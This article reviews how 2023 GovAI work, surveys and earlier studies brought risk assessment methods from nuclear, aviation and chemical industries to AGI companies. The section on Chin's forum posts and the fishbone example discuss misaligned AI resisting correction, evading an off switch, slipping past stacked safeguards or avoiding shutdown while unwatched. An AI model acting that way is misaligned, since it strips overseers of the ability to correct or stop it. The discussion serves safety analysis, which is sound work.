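# The 2023 reviews that brought risk assessment methods from hazardous industries to AGI companies

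## Risk assessment in hazardous industries and its first uses on AI before 2023

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether that is acceptable. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical firms do it routinely, usually because the law requires it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) came to it late. In 2023 two papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, aimed to speed up its adoption at companies whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. For one paper, GovAI researchers asked 51 experts what AGI companies should do. For the other, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological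 laboratories and picked ten for AGI companies to use on catastrophic risks. By "catastrophic" they loosely mean harm on the scale of several million deaths, or a severe breakdown of the social and political order.

Koessler and Schuett expected risk managers in other industries to find all ten techniques obvious, since their aim was to bring established methods to AGI companies. They assumed that some of these companies already used some of the techniques, but that gaps remained.

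### Terms, steps and standards

Risk managers have never agreed on one definition of risk. Koessler and Schuett define it as the possibility that an undesired event will occur. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the text of the international standard ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers unexpected benefits as well as harms. Safety engineers tend to define it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use this definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It lets engineers compare the size of different risks.

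A risk source is anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. Because sources have sources of their own, Koessler and Schuett often treat a source as a smaller risk that deserves its own assessment. Engineers also use the term "hazard" for a potential source of harm. A safeguard is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. ISO calls safeguards "controls" and warns that they do not always have the intended effect.

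The assessment has three steps: identification (what could go wrong and why), analysis (how it would happen, how likely it is and what would follow) and evaluation (whether the risk is acceptable). Koessler and Schuett illustrate identification with an example from a book on aviation safety, in which an aircraft tyre has burst. The assessor starts from the burst tyre and keeps asking why, under headings such as equipment, people and management. Under equipment, one possible cause is mismatched tyres, which can result from replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

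The other two steps are easy to sketch with invented numbers. Most burst tyres cost an airline a delay. The worst case is much worse: in Paris in July 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck the wing of a Concorde, a fuel tank ruptured, and the fire and crash killed 113 people. Suppose that maintenance records show one burst in every 100,000 take-offs, and that tests suggest one burst in 1,000 ruptures a tank. The likelihood of a ruptured tank is then

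$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}$$

per take-off, or one in 100 million. That completes the analysis. For the evaluation the airline needs a limit that it set beforehand. If the limit is one in a billion, the risk is ten times too high and the airline has to do something about it. A tank liner that stops 19 ruptures out of 20 would bring the figure down to one in two billion, inside the limit. A rule against mixing tyre versions would help as well, at the other end of the sequence, by preventing some bursts in the first place. Choosing and fitting such safeguards is what risk managers call risk treatment, and the assessment exists to inform it.

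ISO 31000 describes this process for organisations of any kind and size. The current edition dates from February 2018 and replaced one from 2009. ISO states that the standard is guidance and cannot be used for certification. It confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. The companion standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 31010:2019, lists techniques for carrying out the steps. Koessler and Schuett took much of their vocabulary from ISO 31000 and their starting list of techniques from IEC 31010.

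### How three industries came to rely on it

Nuclear regulators at first asked whether a reactor could withstand a fixed list of accidents. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor core and estimated how often each would happen. Critics attacked the estimates, and the method had little influence on regulation until 1979, when a stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The inquiries into that accident recommended using the method much more widely.

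In aviation, the pressure came largely through certification. Since 1970, US rules for large aircraft have required manufacturers to show that any failure that would prevent a safe landing is "extremely improbable". In practice, engineers read this as a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites that figure and a record of one accident per two million commercial flights, then cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against complacency. Airlines also began paying far more attention to how crews talk to each other after 1977, when two mechanically sound jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. A 2013 annex to the international aviation treaty brought together the duties of states and airlines to manage safety across the whole organisation.

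Accidents shaped the chemical industry's safety rules. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in 1974, after the plant's staff had installed a makeshift bypass pipe without a proper design. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. The European Community's 1982 Seveso directive required operators to identify their major accident hazards and show that they had dealt with them. The United States made formal hazard analysis compulsory for many chemical processes in 1992, after the Bhopal disaster in India and explosions at home.

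These industries learned much of what they know from disasters that left survivors and wreckage and were followed by an inquiry. Learning this way is poorly suited to the risks that Koessler and Schuett have in mind. They write that catastrophes from AI have never happened and most likely will not happen twice.

### Safety cases

Some regulators go beyond risk assessment and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a later GovAI paper that Koessler and Schuett co-wrote, divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

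For the tyre, the scope might be one type of aircraft, with the new liner, on paved runways that ground staff sweep for debris. The objective is to keep tank ruptures to fewer than one in a billion take-offs. The evidence would include the burst records, the liner tests and the calculation. In the argument, the airline has to connect the evidence to the objective, for instance by explaining why tests on new liners are a fair guide to liners that have been in a wing for ten years. Reviewers assume the aircraft is unsafe until the airline persuades them otherwise.

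A technique such as a fault tree provides evidence for a safety case. The tree is a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it, perhaps with a probability for the failure. Somebody still has to argue that the tree has no missing branches, that the probabilities hold for aircraft in service, and that the result is low enough. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case is neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices. But the argument also depends on the evidence, and Feakins and colleagues insist that risk assessment has to supply the material for it, from the first design to decommissioning. Otherwise the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

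Safety cases are largely a British invention. Feakins and colleagues trace their formal introduction to the country's nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s weakened confidence in this approach, because a firm could comply with the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. In the best-known British accident, a fire in 1988 destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for every offshore installation, and regulations of 1992 made them compulsory. The defence and aerospace industries also adopted safety cases, as did makers of self-driving cars later.

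Safety cases are widely used, and most practitioners think they are effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety cases can give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

### Failure analysis in an AI audit

In an early use of risk assessment methods from hazardous industries on AI, Raji and colleagues, all but one of them at Google, adopted failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers using FMEA work out how a design could fail and what would follow, then rank the failures so they can deal with the worst first. The team knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of AI systems in production.

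In their scheme, FMEA is part of an internal audit that a company's staff carry out before a product launch. A "failure" is a breach of the company's declared principles, such as fairness or privacy. The auditors begin the FMEA early, while they are still mapping who is building what, and use it to decide what to test. Then they try to provoke the failures they listed, update the analysis with what they find, and rate each risk high, medium or low by its combined likelihood and severity.

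Raji and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented consultancy with two invented clients. The first wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The analysis shows that even this booth would exclude some people, such as autistic customers and those from cultures with other ideas about smiling for a photograph. The second client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may break up a family that could have recovered and a missed case may leave a child dead. The consultancy builds the booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and asking customers to opt in. The screening tool might stall or never go ahead.

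Since neither client exists, the exercise shows how the procedure would run, but not whether it would catch anything that a competent product team would miss. The evaluation step is also thin, because it sets no limit on how much a classifier's error rates may differ between groups. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define such a threshold, but they leave setting one for AI to later work. They also acknowledge another weakness, that internal auditors share an employer with the people they audit.

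### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI applied hazard analysis to a real product, Codex, a language model that wrote computer code. Programmers used it through GitHub's Copilot assistant. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, presented some of the findings, with the stated hope of making such analysis normal in large machine learning projects. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the full method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

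Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex's abilities before they assessed its risks, because nobody knew what it could do. An engineer who assesses a pump, by contrast, already knows what the pump does. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but did poorly with four or more. It failed every task that needed several processes to run at once and share data safely.

With those results in hand they listed hazards and gave each a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes any death) to 4 (minor), and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They would have preferred numbers for the probabilities but often lacked the data, so they used the words. Each combination, such as 2B, leads to a decision. Their sample of the analysis has three hazards:

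| Hazard | First rating | Main safeguards | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build an aerospace or weapons system | 1E: acceptable with management review | Rate limits; limits on generating helper functions | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B: unacceptable, stop and rectify | Usage policies, blocked completions, data curation | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |
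| Codex answers buggy code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop and rectify | Security tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |

The first row is the closest to catastrophic risk. The safeguards move its rating from 1E to 3E, which leads to the same decision. They lower the severity, although one would expect a rate limit to lower the probability, which was already at the bottom of the scale. The hazard is acceptable because its probability is rated E, and it is rated E because Codex was not yet good enough to be of much help. Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as the model advanced, and prescribed repeated testing for as long as the product was in use. The severity scale is also limited for assessing catastrophes, because one death and a million deaths both get a 1.

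Even so, the work of Khlaaf and colleagues is the most complete early application of these methods to AI. They identified hazards, rated them and attached a decision to each rating, at a company that was about to sell the system they were assessing. To choose safeguards, they recommended the principle from British safety law that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety gained against its cost.

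### Dobbe's case for system safety

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022), of Delft University of Technology, distrusts calculations like the tyre example. Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's work on accidents in automated systems and applies them to AI. Three are directly relevant to the choice of risk assessment technique. Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Explaining an accident as a chain of causes and effects leaves out the organisation in which it happened. A low probability of failure does not guarantee safety, so there may be better ways to think about safety than in probabilities.

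Predictive policing shows what Dobbe means by the first of these. Suppose engineers remove all measurable bias from a model that predicts crime. Officers still use their discretion, and still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next model, a fault that nobody would find by inspecting the model alone.

Dobbe discusses the causes of accidents using the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Most press coverage focused on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its safety culture.

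Dobbe wants designers to define the states that a system must never enter, instead of tracing chains of failures, and then to decide who or what will keep the system out of those states. The controller, whether human or machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a reasonably accurate model of how it behaves. Dobbe finds this approach missing from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores.

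These examples all analyse accidents after the fact, when investigators know where to look. They don't show whether the same approach would have found the hazards beforehand, and Dobbe thinks it would be naive to expect a simple transfer to systems as flexible as AI. Later work still uses the argument. Koessler and Schuett cite Dobbe to support the view that catastrophic risks from AI arise from interacting technical, political and social factors, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the International AI Safety Report, relies on the same chapter.

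### Chin's forum posts

Unlike the work described above, Chin's *Embedding safety in ML development* (2022) was mainly about an AI system that escapes human control. The post, published on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, borrowed the bow tie diagram from industrial safety. The diagram puts an undesired event in the center, with lines connecting it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards block the lines on both sides.

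Chin treats misalignment as the hazard, meaning that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. Two threats make it dangerous, optimisation (the system's power to steer the world towards its goal) and influence (its reach into the world). If either is missing, the misaligned system does little harm. The safeguards are mostly proposals from alignment research. One, the quantiliser, is an AI that picks at random from, for example, the best tenth of its options and so avoids the most extreme one. Others are confining the system, deciding not to deploy it, and switching it off once something has gone wrong.

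The most useful part of the post is Chin's notes on how most of these safeguards can fail. An off switch, for example, does little good if the AI resists correction, and how to build an AI that does not resist was largely an open problem. Chin proposes stacking imperfect barriers to reduce the chance that something gets through all of them. This is sound as long as the barriers fail for different reasons, but it is much less reassuring against a capable system that is looking for a way past all of them. Chin does not quantify any of this, and aimed only to be "safe for now" from misaligned AI, leaving aside misuse and the longer term.

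A second post by Chin that year introduced several other tools from engineering safety. Koessler and Schuett name it as the work most similar to their own and call it "great but much more shallow".

### What the review found missing

By 2023 there had been several separate attempts to assess AI risks, but there was no overview. Koessler and Schuett complain that people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI had mostly either invented new methods, such as tests for dangerous abilities, or tried a single established one. International bodies had begun to publish frameworks for AI companies, but these lacked concrete detail and did not deal specifically with catastrophe. The only earlier academic review of several established techniques, by Barrett and Baum in 2017, covered a single scenario, in which one superintelligent AI takes over, and did not explain how it had chosen its techniques.

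The complaint is mostly fair, though OpenAI's work deserves a little more credit. Koessler and Schuett classify the Codex analysis under risk identification, as an example of a preliminary hazard analysis, but it covered all three steps of risk assessment and led to decisions. Still, it analyzed only one product, and its scale stopped at a single death. An AGI company that wanted to know which of the older industries' techniques suited catastrophic risks, and why, had nowhere to look it up.

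## The spring 2023 survey of experts on what AGI companies should do

Two months before the review came out, its co-author Jonas Schuett and six GovAI colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey on the more basic question of what AGI companies should do to limit risk. Experts rated how far they agreed with 50 short statements. They agreed with almost all of them, and most of all with the statement about assessing risks before deployment.

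The researchers had a simple model of how a safety practice becomes law. Companies try things out, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them up, and lawmakers adopt the standards. The survey was mainly meant to help with the second step by finding out which practices already had broad support. It was well timed, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in early May, while the survey was open, the White House called in the heads of leading AI companies to talk about the dangers.

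### Who answered, and what they rated

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 51 of them (55%) answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a high response rate for a survey of AI experts. The sample was purposive, meaning the researchers chose whom to ask instead of drawing names at random. They picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by criteria such as publications and job, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing.

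Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI companies. The researchers called these companies "AGI labs" and extended the term to Microsoft and Meta. Most of the other respondents came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Nobody reported working for a government. Of the 33 people who let GovAI publish their names, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic.

The statements came from practices companies already followed or had announced, other researchers' proposals, and conversations with colleagues. Thirty were compulsory and 20 optional, so each statement has between 36 and 51 answers. Respondents rated each statement from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know", which the researchers left out of the averages. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement.

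### What they agreed on

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". All but one statement had majority support, and none drew more than 16.2% disagreement. The table shows the top and bottom of the list, along with the statements in between that are most relevant to risk assessment. It leaves out the percentage of respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed.

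| AGI companies should ... | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| commission third-party audits of models | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| commission external red teams (outsiders who attack a model to find its flaws) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.76 |
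| assess risks before training a powerful model | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 1.65 |
| have a risk committee on the board of directors | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 1.39 |
| adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| let researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 |
| not deploy a model much more capable than any existing one | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
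| notify other AGI companies before deploying a powerful model | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

The top-ranked statement was that companies should "identify, analyze, and evaluate" the risks. These are the three steps of risk assessment in ISO 31000, in order. So 47 of the 51 experts strongly agreed that AGI companies should follow the process that nuclear operators and airlines already use.

The statement about warning rivals was the least popular. Schuett and colleagues wonder whether respondents thought this undesirable or just unrealistic. They add that companies may already do it, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they think was probably not a coincidence. But two companies competing for attention could also release on the same day without warning each other.

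The survey's most revealing answers for a history of risk assessment were about enterprise risk management, which means managing risk across a whole organisation under one framework. The statement gave ISO 31000 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST as examples. Thirteen of the 51 experts answered "I don't know", more than for any other statement, and eight of the 13 worked at AGI companies. The researchers suspect that many had never heard of the concept or of either framework, and admit that they should have explained it better. A similarly worded statement about information security standards drew much more agreement, at 78.4%.

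Of the 38 people who gave a view on enterprise risk management, the kind of framework other industries use to organise risk assessment, 29 were in favour and few opposed it outright. A quarter of the whole group had no opinion on it, although nearly all wanted AGI companies to assess their risks.

### How far to trust the 98%

The 98% is 50 people out of 51. Suppose that GovAI had drawn those 51 at random from a large population of experts. The textbook margin of error breaks down this close to 100% (it gives an upper limit of 101.8%), so Wilson's formula is a better choice. With $\hat p = 50/51$, $n = 51$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it gives

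$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.947 \pm 0.050$$

or roughly 90% to 99.7%. Even at the bottom of that range, support would be overwhelming.

However, the interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the respondents weren't a random sample. 41 of the people on the list didn't answer. If all of them had disagreed, support would have been 50 out of 92, or 54%. That is unlikely, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

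The choice of whom to invite matters more. Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably favoured experts they knew, and that they leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Someone who has made a career of studying the dangers of AGI is likely to think that companies should assess them. Other AI experts may have different assumptions. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), most participants did not know the term "instrumental convergence", which is common in AI safety writing and refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Of that sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks. The two surveys' questions are too different for a direct comparison, but 77% is low for such a mild claim, which suggests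 that inviting different experts in 2023 would have lowered the levels of agreement.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include safety engineers, scholars of technology and organisations, and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their absence from this survey is a serious gap for judging risk assessment, because they have used the methods for decades and have seen them fail. One of them might have shared Dobbe's doubts about calculating probabilities, or asked how the companies meant to use an assessment.

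### Did company staff agree more?

About half the respondents were rating what their own employers, or their employers' rivals, should do. This could bias the answers in either direction. Employees may be reluctant to call for outside audits that their company might find inconvenient. But they can easily endorse the statements that describe what companies were already doing, including pre-deployment risk assessment and dangerous capability evaluations.

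Schuett and colleagues report that company staff agreed with the practices more than any other group, with a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. They describe the difference between company staff and each other group as statistically significant, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. However, the numbers behind this finding are inconsistent with each other.

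The discussion of the results gives 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, but the table of ratings by sector gives 11 of each. Respondents could tick more than one sector, so the table may leave out those who did.

The means are a bigger problem. Averaging the ratings for the 50 statements in the table of ratings by sector gives about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. On those figures, academics agreed slightly more than company staff, so the gap that the researchers set out to explain isn't there.

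There is also something wrong with the significance test. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first is higher (a tie counts as half). The count can't exceed the number of pairs. With 25 company staff and 13 people from civil society, each rating all 50 statements, there would be at most

$$(25 \times 50) \times (13 \times 50) = 812{,}500$$

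pairs. The count in the paper is 1,106,715. And even with the right count, the test would treat a group's hundreds of ratings as independent, when a single enthusiast can supply 50 of them. That makes a difference look far more certain than it is.

The researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any individual statement. Where the gaps were largest, company staff were less supportive than academics and civil society of notifying a government before deployment (0.55 against 1.23) and of pausing training when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91), but much more supportive of letting rival companies' researchers examine their models (1.22 against 0.25). With so few respondents and so many statements, some gaps like these would appear by chance.

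### Easy statements to agree with

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement, and they are surely right. Respondents were asked whether companies should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause if capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous". Someone who wants light restrictions and someone who wants a moratorium can both agree to "appropriate" ones. The statements also set no dates, so one respondent may have read "should" as "should now" and another as "should when AGI is close". The researchers call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find general support that others could build on when working out the details.

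The answers suggest that more specific statements get less support. Safety restrictions in general scored 1.80. Particular ways of restricting a model scored lower: 1.33 for releasing it in stages, 1.25 for not open-sourcing it unless the company can demonstrate that this is safe enough, and 1.19 for offering it only through the company's own interface, although the last statement was only that companies should "strongly consider" this. The researchers point out that the right way to deploy a model may depend on the model, but the same goes for risk assessment. The statement that 98% of respondents agreed with doesn't specify who should do the assessment, which technique they should use, or what result should stop a deployment, so two people who strongly agreed with it could disagree about all three.

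Respondents also never had to choose between practices or decide how long a release should wait for an assessment. They could agree with all 50 statements, and they suggested 50 more. Some of those would have made good survey questions. One was that companies should publicly predict how often harmful incidents will happen, which would give outsiders something to check. Another was that companies should involve the public in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. The closest statements on the original list were that companies should state how much risk they would accept and that they should publish assessments with a justification for the remaining risk, which was the nearest the list came to a safety case.

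Respondents gave only ratings, so we can't know their reasons. The best substitute is a one-hour online workshop that GovAI held for the same group of experts on 5 May, three days before the survey closed. The researchers asked the 21 people who came what stood in the way of best practices. Participants said that there were no agreed criteria for judging an audit or a dangerous capability evaluation, and that the field was changing fast while good practices take time to work out. They also said that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did too, but that antitrust law might discourage them from cooperating. Another obstacle they raised was liability, because if a company identifies a risk and discloses it, the disclosure can be used against it in court. This gives companies a reason to avoid thorough risk assessments, which give opposing lawyers more evidence to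 use.

These obstacles usefully qualify the ratings, because they explain how a practice can have universal support without being done well anywhere. The problem persists, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has a category for shortcomings in implementation "despite apparent consensus".

The workshop also produced a list of research questions, including how to adapt existing efforts such as the NIST framework to AGI and what AI auditors could learn from other industries. Koessler, who had helped with research for the survey, was soon working with Schuett on a closely related question.

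### Later surveys

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 survey came in November 2024. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) criticized the earlier survey for not collecting experts' reasons for their answers, and set out to collect them. They invited 303 experts, of whom 76 responded, and asked about 27 measures. The experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk taken from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry.

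Risk assessment and outside audits again ranked near the top, but with less agreement. Depending on the kind of risk, between 70% and 86% of respondents agreed that pre-deployment risk assessment would be effective, and between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits would be. The drop from 98% probably reflects the different question rather than a change of mind, since it is easier to agree that a company should do something than that it will work. If anything, the instructions raised the numbers, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

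The roughly 120 pages of written comments are more informative. Several experts thought that a company assessing its own model would be biased towards releasing it. Some expected assessments to work better for concrete dangers, such as biological weapons, than for diffuse ones, such as the erosion of democracy. Several doubted that anyone could forecast a model's capabilities well enough to assess its risks before it exists, and some warned of "security theatre". In 2023, 94% of respondents had endorsed risk assessment before training, but nobody had asked them how a company would do it.

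The agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were fully independent. Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and at least three people (Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel) answered both. Uuk and colleagues also drew many of their measures from the 2023 list.

Schuett led another survey in September and October 2024, with a much wider group and more specific questions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to answer questions about the points at which an AI system should trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. A quarter of the respondents who gave a sector worked in the public sector. Respondents rated 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2.

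This time the experts disagreed with some of the statements. Mean agreement ranged from 1.56, for the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, to −1.43, for the statement that AI companies alone should set them. Part of this spread comes from the survey's design, because some statements were competing answers to the same question and nobody could consistently agree with all of them. Respondents agreed that a company that crosses a threshold should report it and examine the system more closely before deploying it, but they did not agree on what else the company should do.

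One gap from 2023 also appeared again. Respondents from the private sector were less keen than the rest on making companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). This is consistent with the lukewarm rating that AGI company staff gave in 2023 to notifying governments, but it is only a hint, because the "private sector" here is much broader than the AGI companies and the researchers compared the sectors on many statements.

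The largest of the later studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers the risks and who should deal with them, not company practices. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. On nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, and they gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

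They also expected precautions to reduce the risk but not remove it. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the several million deaths that Koessler and Schuett had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of those efforts short, so, as in 2023, different experts may have pictured quite different measures.

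## How the July 2023 review chose ten techniques and rejected 35

Koessler and Schuett cite the survey in their introduction, where they report that 98% of the experts surveyed wanted AGI companies to assess their risks. They then address a question the survey did not answer, which is what techniques a company should use.

The July 2023 review started with IEC 31010:2019, the standard that lists common risk assessment techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It drew on textbooks, guidelines from international agencies and consultations with risk managers. The search found more than 100 techniques, though most of the popular ones were already in the standard. The review did not cover methods that researchers had invented for AI, such as dangerous capability evaluations, or methods from information security, such as paying outsiders to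 report bugs.

Koessler and Schuett picked these four industries for their long tradition of risk assessment. The chemical industry has a long tradition too but was not included, and its methods came in mainly through the standard, IEC 31010. An example is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. Leaving out the chemical industry probably made little difference, because nine of the ten chosen techniques are in IEC 31010. The exception is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Koessler and Schuett added because it deals with interactions inside complex systems.

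### Criteria and choices

The reviewers narrowed the list with four criteria. A technique had to be able to assess harm to society, not just to the company using it, and to account for events that are very unlikely but very harmful. The reviewers excluded techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at an AGI company where a slip could cause a catastrophe. They also excluded many techniques for checking the reliability of hardware, because they expected hardware reliability to matter much less for AI than for aircraft or reactors.

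Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider the last two exclusions if circumstances changed, for instance if staff had to oversee a dangerous AI system or if one AI system kept another in check. Companies have since begun using one model to screen what another produces, so some of the hardware techniques should be reconsidered. The exclusion for routine tasks was questionable even in 2023. In their example of the fishbone method, Koessler and Schuett suggest asking whether a model could avoid being shut down while researchers change shifts and nobody is watching it. Watching a model for a whole shift is a routine task, and nuclear engineers estimate how often operators make mistakes in such tasks with human reliability analysis, one of the techniques this exclusion removed.

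Among the techniques that passed, they favoured those that can handle interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and shed light on the future. They preferred qualitative techniques, since nobody has good probabilities for unprecedented events, but they thought companies should at least attempt numbers and so kept some quantitative ones. Where several techniques were very similar, they kept one. The result was this list:

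| Step | Technique | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories | Strongly recommended |
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and looking for risks in them | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Working back from an event to its causes | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collecting and comparing expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
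| Analysis | Causal mapping | Drawing how causes and consequences affect each other | Recommended |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Placing safeguards between causes, an event and its consequences | Recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how each event changes the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | STPA | Looking for ways that control of a system could fail | Encouraged |
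| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rating risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Asking standard questions before recurring decisions | Encouraged |

The grades don't match the priorities very well. The listed techniques that deal best with interactions are causal mapping, cross-impact analysis and STPA, but none of them has the top grade. Risk matrices have it, even though they rate each risk separately. The time and effort required seem to explain much of this. Cross-impact analysis can take months, and STPA is slow to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow ties and save STPA for complex issues. That is sensible advice for a company that has nothing in place, but a company that adopted only the three strongly recommended techniques would have a list of risks, some forecasts and a risk matrix, and no way of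 seeing how one risk might set off another.

### The 35 rejections

The appendix has 35 rows of rejected techniques, some of which cover two close relatives, with a reason for each. (Safety cases are neither there nor among the ten.) Grouped by main reason, the rows look like this:

| Main reason | Rows | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Made for hardware, or too simple for AI | 10 | Fault trees, event trees, cause-consequence analysis, master logic diagrams, failure modes analysis, HAZOP, layers of protection analysis, critical control points, Markov analysis, reliability centred maintenance |
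| Only about money, or neglects rare events | 5 | Business impact analysis, value at risk, expected shortfall, Monte Carlo simulation, S-curves |
| Best for routine tasks | 2 | Human reliability analysis, job hazard analysis |
| Similar to another technique, or already part of one | 13 | Brainstorming, interviews, surveys, nominal group technique, cindynic approach, what-if analysis, structured what-if technique, change analysis, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, risk indices, "as low as reasonably practicable", frequency-number diagrams |
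| Too vague, or needs a known ideal to compare with | 5 | Hazard identification workshops, preliminary hazard analysis, process mapping, root cause analysis, gap analysis |

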